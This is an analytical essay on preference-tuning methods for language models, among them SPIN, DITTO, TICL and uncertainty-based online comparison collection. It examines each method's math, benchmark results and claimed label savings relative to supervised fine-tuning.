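$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPIN}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\lambda \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)} - \lambda \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

where $y$ is the written answer, $\pi_t$ is the model at the start of the round, $y'$ is an answer by $\pi_t$, and $\lambda$ does the work of $\beta$ in DPO. This is the DPO loss with two changes. The written answer always wins, and the reference is the model from the previous round instead of the original SFT model.

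SFT on Ines's emails would only make her wording more probable. SPIN also makes "I hope this email finds you well" less probable, because the phrase keeps appearing in the losing drafts.

Chen and colleagues started from Zephyr-7B-SFT-Full, a version of the pretrained Mistral 7B that Hugging Face had fine-tuned on 200,000 dialogues from the UltraChat collection. They ran four rounds of SPIN on 50,000 prompts from those dialogues. The model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 63.2 percent. The first round added 2.7 points, the second 1.3, and the last two about 1.0 together. By comparison, two more passes of SFT over all 200,000 dialogues added no more than 1 point.

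A related model, trained with DPO on 62,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4, scored about as well as SPIN did after one round and worse than it did after two. Reusing old demonstrations therefore helped about as much as training on 62,000 new comparisons, at least on these benchmarks. OpenAI's models generated the UltraChat dialogues used as demonstrations, although the paper calls them human data, so the experiment provides little evidence about the value of human writing.

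### Why the signal fades

At the start of a round, $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_t$ are the same model, both logarithms are zero, and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$. The first update then moves the parameters in the direction

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)\big] = \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

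The second term is zero on average because the model's probabilities must sum to one, so raising the probability of some answers lowers that of others. This leaves the SFT update, multiplied by $\lambda/2$. Each round of SPIN therefore starts in the same direction as SFT, apart from sampling noise, and diverges only once the model has changed.

The two methods also share a destination. Chen and colleagues prove that SPIN stops when the model's answers have the same distribution as the written ones, and they acknowledge that this puts a ceiling on performance. They also work out the ideal result of a single round:

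$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

Here $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of the written answers. Suppose 80 percent of Ines's emails give a date in the first sentence, 20 percent of the model's do, and the emails don't differ in any other way. With $\lambda = 2$, the model's share rises from 20 to 50 percent in the first round, to 67 percent in the second, and to 74 percent in the third. It never passes 80 percent, even if Ines would prefer a date in every email.

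Late rounds can also harm the model. Training still marks the written answer as the winner once the model's drafts are just as good, so the model learns accidental differences between the two. If a draft matches the written answer word for word, the two logarithms cancel and the loss is $\log 2$ whatever probability the model gives that answer. *SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attributes SPIN's instability to this. In its experiments, SPIN's average score peaked at iteration 2 and then declined.

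Their remedy is to score the two answers separately. With as many drafts as written answers, the loss for a pair becomes

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(y)\big) - \log\sigma\big(-r(y')\big), \qquad r(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}$$

When the two answers are identical, this is lowest at $r = 0$, so it keeps the model from drifting as it could under the SPIN loss.

*Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different remedy, T-SPIN, which adds an answer from the initial model to every pair and trains the model to prefer its recent answers to its first ones. This second comparison still provides a training signal when the comparison between written and recent answers no longer does. T-SPIN also drops the reference model, because an answer can become much more probable relative to the reference and still be improbable. SPIN can widen the gap between written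 answers and the model's drafts while making both less probable. Under either remedy, the written answers remain the target, so their quality still limits how good the model can become.

### 26,000 examples against 200,000

*IRIS* (Liao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods under the same conditions and introduced a new one, IRIS, which also scores written answers and drafts separately. It gives extra weight to drafts that the model wrongly favors, and evens out the weights as the model gets closer to the written answers. After two rounds on 26,000 UltraChat examples, the model averaged 42.53 percent on ten benchmarks, compared with 41.99 percent for SFT on all 200,000 examples. Taken at face value, this is a label-saving ratio of at least 7.7 over SFT.

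However, the starting model was again Zephyr-7B-SFT-Full, which had already trained on the full 200,000 demonstrations, including the 26,000 used here. The IRIS model had therefore learned from as many different demonstrations as the baseline, so the label-saving ratio is 1 and the method saved no writing. The result still suggests that a team which has already trained on a large set can gain more by contrasting about an eighth of it with the model's own answers than by further SFT.

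The earlier papers make similar claims. *SPACE* reports that its method beat SFT using 50,000 examples to SFT's 200,000, and *Triplets Better Than Pairs* reports that its method used a quarter of the examples to match SFT on the full set. Both papers used a Zephyr model, and the same objection probably applies to it. Both also used Mistral 7B, and a saving measured from its pretrained version would avoid the problem.

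Liao and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which its developer had already tuned to follow instructions, presumably with other data. The table gives each method's average score on the ten benchmarks, using the best of five rounds for the self-play methods:

| Training | Zephyr-7B-SFT-Full | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 38.35% | 50.19% |
| SFT on 200,000 examples | 41.99% | 52.19% |
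| SPIN on 50,000 examples | 41.17% | 53.88% |
| SPACE on 50,000 examples | 42.40% | 54.52% |
| T-SPIN on 50,000 examples | 43.56% | 55.73% |
| IRIS on 50,000 examples | 44.57% | 56.18% |

According to the paper's text, every self-play method beats SFT, but its results show that SPIN never caught up with SFT on Zephyr. On Qwen, all four methods beat SFT with a quarter as many examples. If UltraChat was new to Qwen, the label-saving ratio there is at least 4, which makes the Qwen result better evidence than the Zephyr one.

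The saving is still relative to a weak baseline, since SFT on 200,000 dialogues improved Qwen by only 2 points, perhaps because the model could already write answers of that quality. The benchmarks also test things like arithmetic, general knowledge and the ability to follow precise instructions, not how closely the answers resemble the written ones. The instruction test alone accounts for about a third of IRIS's 4-point lead over SFT.

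### Seven demonstrations

*Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) introduces DITTO, a method for people who will write fewer than ten demonstrations. It starts with a short run of SFT on these demonstrations, stopping before the model memorizes them. The resulting model writes ten answers to each prompt, and after every ten DPO updates, the current version writes ten more.

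DITTO then ranks everything written so far:

$$D_E \succeq D_t \succeq D_{t-1} \succeq \cdots \succeq D_0$$

$D_E$ is the set of demonstrations, $D_t$ holds the answers of the current version, and $D_0$ holds those of the model after SFT. Each training batch mixes three kinds of pair from this ranking:

| Share of the batch | Winner | Loser | What the pairs do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Demonstration | Current version's answer | Correct the faults the model has now |
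| 20% | Demonstration | Earlier version's answer | Keep old faults from coming back |
| 10% | Later version's answer | Earlier version's answer | Reward progress that falls short of the demonstration |

The last kind of comparison lets a draft that has dropped the pleasantries but still puts the date last rank above one with both faults. Without it, training would make every output except the seven demonstrations less likely, and the model would soon just repeat them.

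In the main experiments, the model wrote four sets of answers for seven demonstrations, 280 answers in total. The ranking contains almost 4,500 possible pairs of these answers and demonstrations, and training used about 960. These pairs all depend on seven human labels and the assumption that the ranking is right, which it sometimes isn't. The model's performance fell by about 3 percent at the second iteration before recovering, so answers from that version were probably no better than the answers ranked below them.

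Shaikh and colleagues suggest that DITTO, unlike SPIN, can outperform the demonstrations it learns from. They prove that the model can earn a higher reward than the demonstrations if, roughly, it ends up close enough to the best possible policy, but nobody can measure that distance for a real writer. The method's derivation also assumes that the demonstrator already writes as well as possible by his or her own standards, in which case the model could not do better.

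### Tests on authors and on users

The researchers took ten authors from each of two collections, one of students' emails and blog posts and the other of news articles. They used seven texts per author for training and held back the rest. All the trained models started from Mistral 7B Instruct. The researchers gave GPT-4 a text by the author and two generated texts, and it picked the generated text that sounded more like the author.

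| Method | Student writing | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, demonstrations in the prompt | 46.89% | 40.37% |
| GPT-4, demonstrations in the prompt | 63.89% | 53.70% |
| SPIN | 51.56% | 62.13% |
| SFT | 56.78% | 73.89% |
| DITTO | **71.67%** | **82.50%** |

These are average win rates against all the other methods, including two models that saw no demonstrations, so 71.67 percent is not DITTO's win rate against SFT alone. DITTO's lead over SFT is 15 points on student writing and 9 on news. SFT was erratic with so little data, so part of DITTO's advantage at this scale is reliability. SFT's results for individual students ranged from 18 to 86 percent. Two of the ten students account for more than half of DITTO's average lead, and SFT did better for one student.

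SPIN did worse than SFT on both collections, which fits its design for datasets thousands of times larger.

SFT and DITTO started from the same model and used the same seven texts, so this comparison avoids the problem with IRIS. But it measures the gain only at a fixed number of labels, so it doesn't show how many times more labels SFT would need to match DITTO. Estimating that ratio would require SFT runs with more demonstrations. The news collection had enough articles for such runs for some writers, who each had more than 50.

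A second test had sixteen participants, many of them PhD students used to prompting language models. Each wrote two emails for each of two tasks, and could edit a GPT-4 draft instead of starting from scratch. Each then judged blind comparisons between five methods on two new tasks. DITTO won 68.8 percent of its comparisons, SFT 55.5 percent, GPT-4 with the four emails in its prompt 51.6 percent, and GPT-4 with a prompt the participants had refined themselves 46.9 percent. GPT-4 with neither the emails nor a refined prompt won 27.3 percent.

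These percentages also average each method's results across its opponents. Each method appeared in 128 comparisons, only 32 of which compared DITTO and SFT directly. DITTO won 88 of its comparisons and SFT won 71. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these averages imply that DITTO would beat SFT about 61 percent of the time, a modest advantage that requires nothing extra from the user. The user study matters more than the author tests because people judged the results of training on their own emails.

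### Prompting a stronger model instead

A year later, in *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning*, Cho, Sharma and colleagues (2025) ran DITTO again on the same two collections. Cho had also worked on DITTO, so the replication was not fully independent. The new judge, GPT-4o, received five texts by the author instead of one. It could distinguish the 20 chosen authors from other people about 97 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for the original judge on student writing.

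Against the writers' own texts, DITTO won only 25 percent of the time on student writing and 10 percent on news, while a perfect imitation would win 50 percent. Claude 3 Sonnet, a much stronger model than the Mistral 7B used with DITTO, beat DITTO 74 percent of the time on student writing and 86.5 percent on news with only examples in its prompt. GPT-4o, also prompted with examples, beat DITTO 42.5 percent of the time on student writing and 76.5 percent on news. Cho and colleagues suspect that Claude may have seen the news articles in pretraining, so the student results are more reliable.

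This doesn't show that prompting beats training on the same model. In the original tests, Mistral with examples in its prompt did much worse than Mistral trained with DITTO. But someone with seven emails and access to a strong model may get better results by pasting the emails into a prompt. Both models are now old. Cho and colleagues left out SFT because the original paper had already found it inferior, so the evidence for DITTO's lead over SFT still comes from the original tests.

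TICL moves the idea behind DITTO into the prompt. The model imitates one of a writer's texts, compares its attempt with the original and explains what went wrong. The failed attempts and explanations then go into the prompt beside the real texts. On student writing, Claude's win rate against the student writers was 43.5 percent with examples alone, 46.0 percent with failed attempts added and 54.5 percent with explanations as well. Most of the gain came from the explanations, which state differences that the model would otherwise have to work out from a bare comparison. The model writes both the attempts and the explanations, so neither takes human effort. The method worked poorly with small models, including Mistral 7B Instruct.

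### Four demonstrations against 500 comparisons

Shaikh and colleagues also tested demonstrations against comparisons. One researcher wrote four short emails, two inviting lab mates to get ice cream and two canceling a seminar. The same person then judged 500 pairs of answers by Mistral 7B Instruct. The team trained one model with DITTO on the four emails and others with DPO on up to 500 comparisons.

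When the model that wrote the answers had not been fine-tuned, 500 comparisons brought performance no closer to DITTO's. Comparisons helped when the answers came from a model already trained with SFT on the four emails, but matching DITTO would have taken more than 500.

Much of this comes from how the emails are written. One has the pun "EYE SCREAM", and another tells people to be there or be a melted ice cream cone. Mistral would rarely write such things unprompted. When shown two stiff invitations, the annotator could pick the less stiff one, but that choice couldn't convey the pun.

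Suppose a fraction $q$ of the model's drafts has some trait that the user wants. The model can learn the trait from a comparison only if one email has it and the other doesn't, because anything the two have in common cancels in the difference between their scores. Two drafts differ in this way with probability $2q(1-q)$. If the user's own email always has the trait, it differs from a draft with probability $1-q$.

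| Drafts with the trait | Pairs of drafts that differ in it | Drafts that differ from the written email |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 18% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 18% | 10% |

If one draft in a thousand contains a pun, only about one in 500 comparisons can be used to train the model to write puns, and even then the annotator may choose the other draft for an unrelated reason. Every email written as a demonstration contains a pun. SFT on these demonstrations raises $q$, which helps explain why comparisons became useful afterward.

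The last row shows the same fading signal as SPIN. Once most drafts have the trait, a draft paired with the written email rarely differs from it in that trait, while judged pairs of drafts differ more often. This favors collecting demonstrations first and comparisons later, as the budget experiments did. However, it leaves out people's time, since every judged pair needs someone to judge it, while pairs with the written email need no further human work once the email exists.

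With answers from the untrained model, 500 comparisons could not replace four demonstrations, so $k$, the number of comparisons needed to replace one demonstration, was above 125. Ines breaks even when $k$ is six. At her pace, four emails take 8 minutes and 500 comparisons take 2 hours and 47 minutes. Comparisons would save her time only if each email took more than 42 minutes to write.

In the second version of the test, the four emails had already been used for SFT, so the 500 judgments added work without replacing any writing. Training on the judgments still fell short of DITTO, which used the same four emails and no further labels.

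These figures measure the value of comparisons against demonstrations as DITTO uses them. With plain SFT, each demonstration would be worth less and $k$ would be lower. In the book-summary experiments, which used SFT as the baseline, $k$ was about 1. The two results differ so much partly because the tasks differ. A model trained on thousands of demonstrations already writes passable summaries, and people can usefully choose between them, whereas the ice cream emails were far from anything the model would write.

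The test is also very small, and Shaikh and colleagues call it a preliminary approximation. Its only annotator was on the research team and had the ideal emails in mind, and each win rate came from only 20 pairs, which leaves an uncertainty of about 11 points either way. A fixed model also generated the answers to be judged. In a real preference loop, if the first judgments made the model even slightly more playful, later pairs would be more informative.

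### Conditions for success

To find out which parts of DITTO mattered, the researchers removed or changed them one at a time and measured the win rate on student writing:

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| DITTO | 70.1% |
| No pairs between model versions | 68.1% |
| No pairs with earlier versions' answers | 63.6% |
| All drafts written at the start | 57.3% |
| Reference model updated as training goes on | 45.8% |

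Using fresh drafts added 13 points. Liao and colleagues also found that fresh drafts helped when they had tens of thousands of demonstrations. Their model scored about 42.1 percent after five passes over one set of drafts, and 43.1 percent after two passes over that set and two over a new one. Fresh drafts help because, as the model improves, the old ones show faults it no longer has.

Updating the reference hurt results the most. With a fixed reference, the KL penalty limits how far the model can move in total. Updating the reference each round resets the penalty to zero, so the model can drift a little further every time. SPIN does this, which may be tolerable with 50,000 demonstrations, but with seven the model probably overfits.

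Most of the improvement from adding demonstrations came with the first three. Compared with a single demonstration, two raised the win rate by 5 percent, three by 12 percent, and seven by only 15 percent. After writing three emails, a user might therefore do better to spend further time on something else, such as judging the model's new drafts. Using ten drafts per demonstration instead of two raised the win rate by 21 percent, but the gains leveled off beyond ten. Running more than six iterations made the model worse.

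DITTO also tended to improve more over prompting when an author's demonstrations resembled one another. A language model rated how consistent each author's texts were, and these ratings had a correlation of 0.42 with the improvement. So Ines may need separate models for writing to her clients and to her friends.

DITTO needs a model that already follows instructions. When the researchers fine-tuned the base version of Mistral on the demonstrations with SFT, it won only 10 percent of its comparisons with DITTO, which started from the instruction-tuned version. Seven demonstrations can adjust a model's style only because its developers have already trained it on many others.

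Training on seven demonstrations took 15 minutes with DITTO and 2 with SFT. DITTO also made the model forget some of its earlier skills. After training on one author's demonstrations, the share of programming problems it solved at the first attempt fell from 31 to 13 percent, and it sometimes replied that it had no idea how to write code. Because DITTO trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged, the researchers could switch the add-on off for unrelated requests. When they used the original model to choose when to switch it off, the score returned to 31 percent.

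## Collecting comparisons as the model changes

DITTO's win rate was 13 points lower when the model generated all its drafts at the start, because a model in training soon stops making the mistakes found in its old drafts. Human comparisons become outdated for the same reason. In a Google DeepMind experiment, tuning with fewer than 20,000 comparisons worked as well as a baseline that used 200,000. The current model wrote each new set of answers, and a measure of uncertainty was used to pick the pair to judge. The baseline was another kind of preference tuning, not SFT, and a reward model made the comparisons instead of people.

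### What old comparisons stop teaching

Suppose Ines's model opens nine drafts in ten with a pleasantry and puts the date first in one draft in a hundred. A comparison can teach the model about either habit only if the two drafts differ in it. After some training, pleasantries are down to 5 percent of drafts and the date comes first in 20 percent. Ines's next thousand comparisons then cover different ground:

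| | Drafts with a pleasantry | Pairs in 1,000 that differ in it | Drafts with the date first | Pairs in 1,000 that differ in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 90% | 180 | 1% | 20 |
| Updated model | 5% | 95 | 20% | 320 |

For the same work, Ines makes sixteen times as many choices that bear on the date. Her old comparisons are still correct, since she dislikes pleasantries as much as ever, but most of them concern a problem that training has nearly fixed. A reward model trained on them also has to score drafts that look less and less like its training examples.

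A team can refresh the answers, the judgments or both, and many experiments called "online" refresh only the answers.

### New answers scored by an old reward model

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) compared training methods on toy problems and language models to find out when new answers help even though the reward model scoring them was trained on the old comparisons. New answers helped most when the best answers were improbable under the starting model. Each update makes better answers more probable, and the next samples come from the updated model, so training can reach answers the starting model would almost never have written. When the best answers were already probable, offline training that imitated good answers could work well.

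Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, used the same labels for offline and online training. An 11-billion-parameter model, standing in for human judges, labeled the answer pairs in four public datasets. The offline runs trained a 770-million-parameter model directly on those pairs. The online runs used the same pairs to train a second judge model, which then compared new answers from the model being trained. Both used the same loss, which is related to DPO's.

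At a given KL divergence from the SFT model, the online runs generally had the higher win rate, and their best results were higher on all four datasets. The researchers tried many settings for the offline runs and only one for the online runs, so poor tuning of the baseline probably doesn't explain the difference. The results show a gain over offline preference tuning at a fixed number of labels, but not what fraction of labels online tuning would save, because the researchers didn't vary the number of comparisons for either method.

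To find the cause, the team saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained offline on them. If online training did better because it used a wider range of answers, this should have closed the gap, but it nearly did so on only one dataset. Light shuffling did no harm, which suggests that pairs remain useful for a while after the model has changed. Even when both answers in every pair were better ones from a fully trained online model, offline training improved only slightly on SFT. It did improve with answers close to those of the starting model, which is also where an online run begins.

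Even with new answers, the second judge agreed less and less often with the large one as the online model changed, and the win rate eventually fell. New judgments could be used to retrain the second judge on the answers it was getting wrong, but none were collected in these experiments.

### Four ways to collect comparisons

Asghari and colleagues also collected new judgments as the model changed. Every run began with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model already trained with SFT. The researchers had 200,000 training prompts from an internal collection, covering subjects such as writing, coding, math and summarization. They set aside 1,000 more prompts for choosing settings and another 1,000 for the final evaluation.

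The simulated annotator, a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored the two answers in each pair and turned the scores into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula. It then drew its choice at random with that probability, so an answer with an 80 percent chance of winning still lost one time in five. Choices arrived in batches of 64. The four arms of the experiment differed as follows:

| Arm | Who writes the judged answers | Which pair goes to the judge | What happens to the choices |
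|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model | Two random answers | They train a reward model, which then trains the language model |
| Periodic | The latest model, replaced every 400 batches | Two random answers | Both models train again from their starting points on all choices so far |
| Online | The current model, updated after every batch | Two random answers out of sixteen | Both models get a small update after each batch |
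| Online with uncertainty | The current model, updated after every batch | The two out of sixteen whose outcome is most uncertain to the reward model | The same, plus an update of the uncertainty estimates |

In the offline arm, only the judged comparisons are old; the language model still trains on its own new answers, scored by the finished reward model. This arm therefore resembles the online runs of Tang and colleagues more than their offline ones, and it is probably a stronger baseline than DPO on a fixed dataset.

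The periodic arm is closest to how companies have usually collected human preferences, in a few large rounds. It replaces the model that writes the answers every 400 batches, or 25,600 choices, so at 20,000 choices it is still identical to the offline arm. By 200,000 choices it has replaced the model seven times. Shorter periods work better but require more training from scratch, so the team switched to small updates for the online arms.

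### The update rule and the collapse

The language model learns from a pair of its answers, $y$ and $y'$. The online arms change its parameters in the direction

$$\Big(p_\phi(y\succ y'\mid x)-\tfrac12+\epsilon\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;-\;\beta\sum_{\ell}\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\bar\theta}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<\ell})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<\ell})\big)$$

$p_\phi$ is the reward model's estimate of the chance that $y$ would win, $\ell$ runs over the tokens of $y$, and $y_{<\ell}$ is the text before token $\ell$. The first term raises the probability of $y$ if $y$ is likely to win and lowers it if $y$ is likely to lose. Training uses each pair in both orders, so both answers get an update.

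The second term is a KL penalty, but the reference model moves. Its parameters $\bar\theta$ are a running average of the language model's recent parameters:

$$\bar\theta_{t+1} = \eta\,\bar\theta_t + (1-\eta)\,\theta_{t+1}$$

With $\eta$ close to 1, the reference follows the model slowly, so the penalty limits how fast the model changes rather than how far it can change in total. Moving the reference ruined DITTO, but DITTO had only seven demonstrations to learn from. In this experiment, new judgments keep arriving and can correct a model that drifts the wrong way.

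Without the small positive number $\epsilon$, which Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge, the win rate in online training rose for a while and then dropped sharply, as it had with earlier online methods. Stopping early or lowering the learning rate avoided the drop, but both gave worse results than adding $\epsilon$.

Suppose the reward model gives Ines's draft B an 80 percent chance of beating draft A. Without the nudge, B's weight in the update is 0.30 and A's is −0.30. A nudge of $\epsilon = 0.05$, a value invented for this example, changes the weights to 0.35 and −0.25. If the reward model rates the two drafts equally, the nudge raises both weights from zero to 0.05, so the update reinforces both drafts.

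Asghari and colleagues don't explain why this prevents the collapse. One possible reason is that the model draws each token of its answers from only the five most probable ones. Reinforcing these answers raises the combined probability of those five tokens, which may keep probability from shifting to unlikely tokens while training pushes down the losing answers. If the model sampled from its full probability distribution, the nudge would average out to zero, as the second term did in the first step of SPIN.

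The online arms also get more training out of each judgment. For every prompt that the judge sees, the model learns from the judged pair and from the pair with the highest and lowest estimated rewards among its sixteen answers. It also learns from two unjudged pairs of answers to another prompt. The team also tried updating the language model directly from the choices, without a reward model. The best result was somewhat better than the offline arm's but well below the online arm's.

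### Choosing a pair by uncertainty

Sixteen answers make 120 possible pairs, and the judge sees only one. The fourth arm picks that pair by estimating where the reward model is still uncertain. It adds 100 small scoring networks, called heads, on top of the main reward model. Each head combines a part with fixed random weights and a part that learns from the judge's choices. The learned parts bring the 100 scores together on answers whose quality the choices have already established, while the random parts keep the scores apart on other answers. All the heads share the main network's representation of the text, so together they add less than 5 percent to its parameters.

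For each pair, every head gives a probability that the first answer would win. The method picks the pair for which these probabilities vary most:

| Pair of drafts | Probabilities from the heads | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two nearly identical drafts | All 50% | 50% | 0 |
| A polite draft and a rude one | All 95% | 95% | 0 |
| Date first and reason first | Half 90%, half 10% | 50% | 0.16 |

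The first and third pairs have the same average, so a single reward model would score both as ties. The heads distinguish the first pair, which has no real difference, from the third, whose difference Ines hasn't yet judged, so only the third pair is worth her time.

The paper's examples fit this description. One prompt asks whether a comment about getting water from vegetables is positive or negative. The lowest-variance pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral." The researchers deliberately chose simple and extreme cases, which came from the reward model before any training, so the examples illustrate the idea but don't show how well it works over a whole run.

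### Where the saving comes from

The arm with uncertainty needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the offline arm at 200,000, a label-saving ratio of more than 10 over offline preference tuning at that level of performance. The periodic and online arms also did much better than the offline arm, though the arm with uncertainty did best. Asghari and colleagues attribute large gains to both online updating and the choice of pairs, but give a ratio only for the two combined.

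The gain from choosing pairs is easier to interpret because the two online arms use the same prompts, number of answers and updates to the language model. The arm that uses uncertainty has a more complex main scoring network, but the team found that this network didn't improve the other arms. Any difference between the two online curves should therefore come from which pair the judge sees.

Much more changes between the offline arm and the online one. The online arm gets judgments of fresh answers, but it also has the nudge, learns from the best and worst of sixteen answers, and trains on an extra prompt for every judged one. The offline arm learns from a single random pair per prompt, in both orders. Some of these additions might help an offline run too. The experiment didn't include an arm with the old comparisons and the new training recipe, which would have shown how much of the gain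 comes from fresh judgments.

### From a factor of 10 to a factor of 1,000

The projected saving at a million choices comes from extending the two fitted curves. How fast the saving grows depends on $\rho$, the ratio of the loop's exponent to the baseline's. If the saving is exactly 10 at 20,000 choices, the formula for the label-saving ratio gives

$$R(n) = 10\left(\frac{n}{20{,}000}\right)^{\rho-1}$$

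For the saving to be exactly 1,000 at a million choices, $50^{\,\rho-1}$ must equal 100, so

$$\rho = 1+\frac{\log 100}{\log 50}\approx 2.2$$

On this reading, the share of prompts that the model loses shrinks a little over twice as fast, on a logarithmic scale, for the loop as for the offline baseline. Small errors in $\rho$ have large effects at a million choices:

| Ratio of the exponents | Saving at one million choices | Offline choices needed to match |
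|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 | 10 million |
| 1.5 | 71 | 71 million |
| 1.8 | 229 | 229 million |
| 2.0 | 500 | 500 million |
| 2.18 | 1,000 | 1 billion |
| 2.4 | 2,400 | 2.4 billion |

The evaluation gives only an imprecise estimate of the ratio. Suppose the offline curve has an exponent of 0.10 and reaches a win rate of 70 percent at 200,000 choices. An exponent of 0.12 with the same endpoint would lower the win rate at 20,000 choices by only 1.8 points, which is hard to detect with 1,000 test prompts. Yet with the loop's curve unchanged, the projected saving would drop from a factor of 1,000 to about 240.

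A million choices is 50 times the number at which the team measured the saving and five times the number of training prompts. The projection extends the offline curve much further, from 200,000 choices to a billion. The same formula makes the two methods equal at about 2,800 choices, so the factor of 10 built up over less than a tenfold increase in labels. The projection assumes that the trend continues for another fiftyfold increase without either curve leveling off, but the measured factor of 10 doesn't depend on the projection or the formula.

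### What a trial with people would add

None of the four arms continued SFT on new demonstrations. The starting model had already been trained with SFT, so a win rate above 50 percent shows that the comparisons improved it, but 20,000 more demonstrations might have improved it as much or more. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how many comparisons replace one demonstration. Even if collecting comparisons as the model changes takes a tenth as many labels as offline preference tuning, it would still take more labels than SFT on any task where the offline method needed more than ten times as many as SFT.

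The judge that made the training choices also scored the finished models, which may have inflated the saving. The simulation also helps the learner because the judge draws its choices from the Bradley-Terry formula, which every reward model in the experiment assumes. Real annotators differ from one another, get tired and sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If the heads' scores for an answer differed because annotators disagreed about it, the method might keep selecting that answer for comparison and learn little.

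Labels could also take longer to collect. Two answers with different reasoning probably take more time to judge than "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", so a tenfold reduction in choices might reduce the hours by less. People would also have to work at the pace of the training, because the model can't write the next batch of answers until they have judged the previous one. Twenty thousand choices in batches of 64 make 313 rounds. At twenty seconds per choice, Ines would need 111 hours, so the method suits a company with many annotators or users better than one person.

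Outside researchers can't easily check the result. Asghari and colleagues say they intend "not to provide sufficient detail to reproduce our results". They don't give the learning rates or the size of the nudge, and the prompts and judge are internal to Google. No replication or trial of the method with human raters appears to have come out by early December 2026. Human trials are expensive. Lambert writes that getting the most out of human preference data takes repeated rounds of training and hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars, and that no open model had released all its human preference data as of 2026.

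### More prompts without more judgments

An earlier experiment seems to contradict the steadily rising curves. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained a 9-billion-parameter GLM-4 model by reinforcement learning on more than 200,000 prompts. Its scores on math and programming tests rose quickly at first and then barely increased, although the reward model's scores kept rising. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average over five tests rose from 50.7 percent after SFT to 53.5 percent with four answers per prompt and 53.6 percent with sixteen.

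In this experiment, Hou and colleagues added prompts for the language model to practice on but kept the reward model fixed. The result shows how soon a fixed set of judgments stops helping, and has little bearing on what new judgments would add. Asghari and colleagues nevertheless cite it as evidence that preference tuning gains little from much more preference data. When Hou and colleagues trained a reward model on more labeled solutions to math problems, it picked correct solutions more reliably. Labeling solutions to new problems helped more than labeling more solutions to the same ones.

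The two results are therefore compatible, and together they suggest collecting new judgments, preferably for varied prompts, before adding more practice. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) likewise found that practice prompts are no substitute for new judgments. In its experiments, raising the share of newly collected training prompts from 10 to 20 or 50 percent made the final model noticeably worse.

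Hou and colleagues found that rising reward did not mean higher test scores. Asghari and colleagues report only win rates from the judge, so it is unclear how much of their improvement would show up on tests with known answers. In the GLM experiments, larger models also gained less from the same reward model. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on three reasoning tests was 4.4 points for the 9-billion-parameter model but 1.9 points for the 200-billion-parameter model. A saving measured on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model may therefore not carry over to much larger ones.

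### Related methods on smaller budgets

Other experiments also support choosing pairs by uncertainty. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, used this method to train a reward model and reached high performance with far fewer queries. The language model stayed fixed, so the gain can't have come from fresh answers by an improving model. According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier research on active selection cut the number of queries by factors of 2 to 5, with a narrower range of prompts.

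The closest later test is by Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*. Their method also uses a set of reward heads, but it asks the judge only about prompts on which the heads favor different answers. For the other prompts, the heads supply the label themselves. The team compared AERO with online DPO, which has every prompt judged and picks pairs at random, and with SEA, an earlier method that also chooses pairs with reward heads. They didn't test the method of Asghari and colleagues. A reward model made the training choices, but a separate judge scored the finished models on AlpacaEval, a public set of instructions:

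| Method | Llama 3 8B: judged pairs | Llama 3 8B: win rate | Qwen2.5 1.5B: judged pairs | Qwen2.5 1.5B: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 29.7% | 0 | 10.1% |
| Online DPO | 38,400 | 40.5% | 64,000 | 12.9% |
| SEA | 27,300 | 44.4% | 45,300 | 14.2% |
| AERO | 18,300 | 44.4% | 31,500 | 15.3% |

On Llama, AERO reached SEA's final win rate with a third fewer judgments, a label-saving ratio of 1.5. Its ratio over online DPO was nearly 6, since an early AERO model had a win rate of 40.6 percent after 6,600 judgments, about what online DPO reached with 38,400. SEA reached the same level with 9,300. Most of the saving over online DPO therefore came from features that AERO and SEA share, such as choosing pairs with reward heads and training on some labels from those heads.

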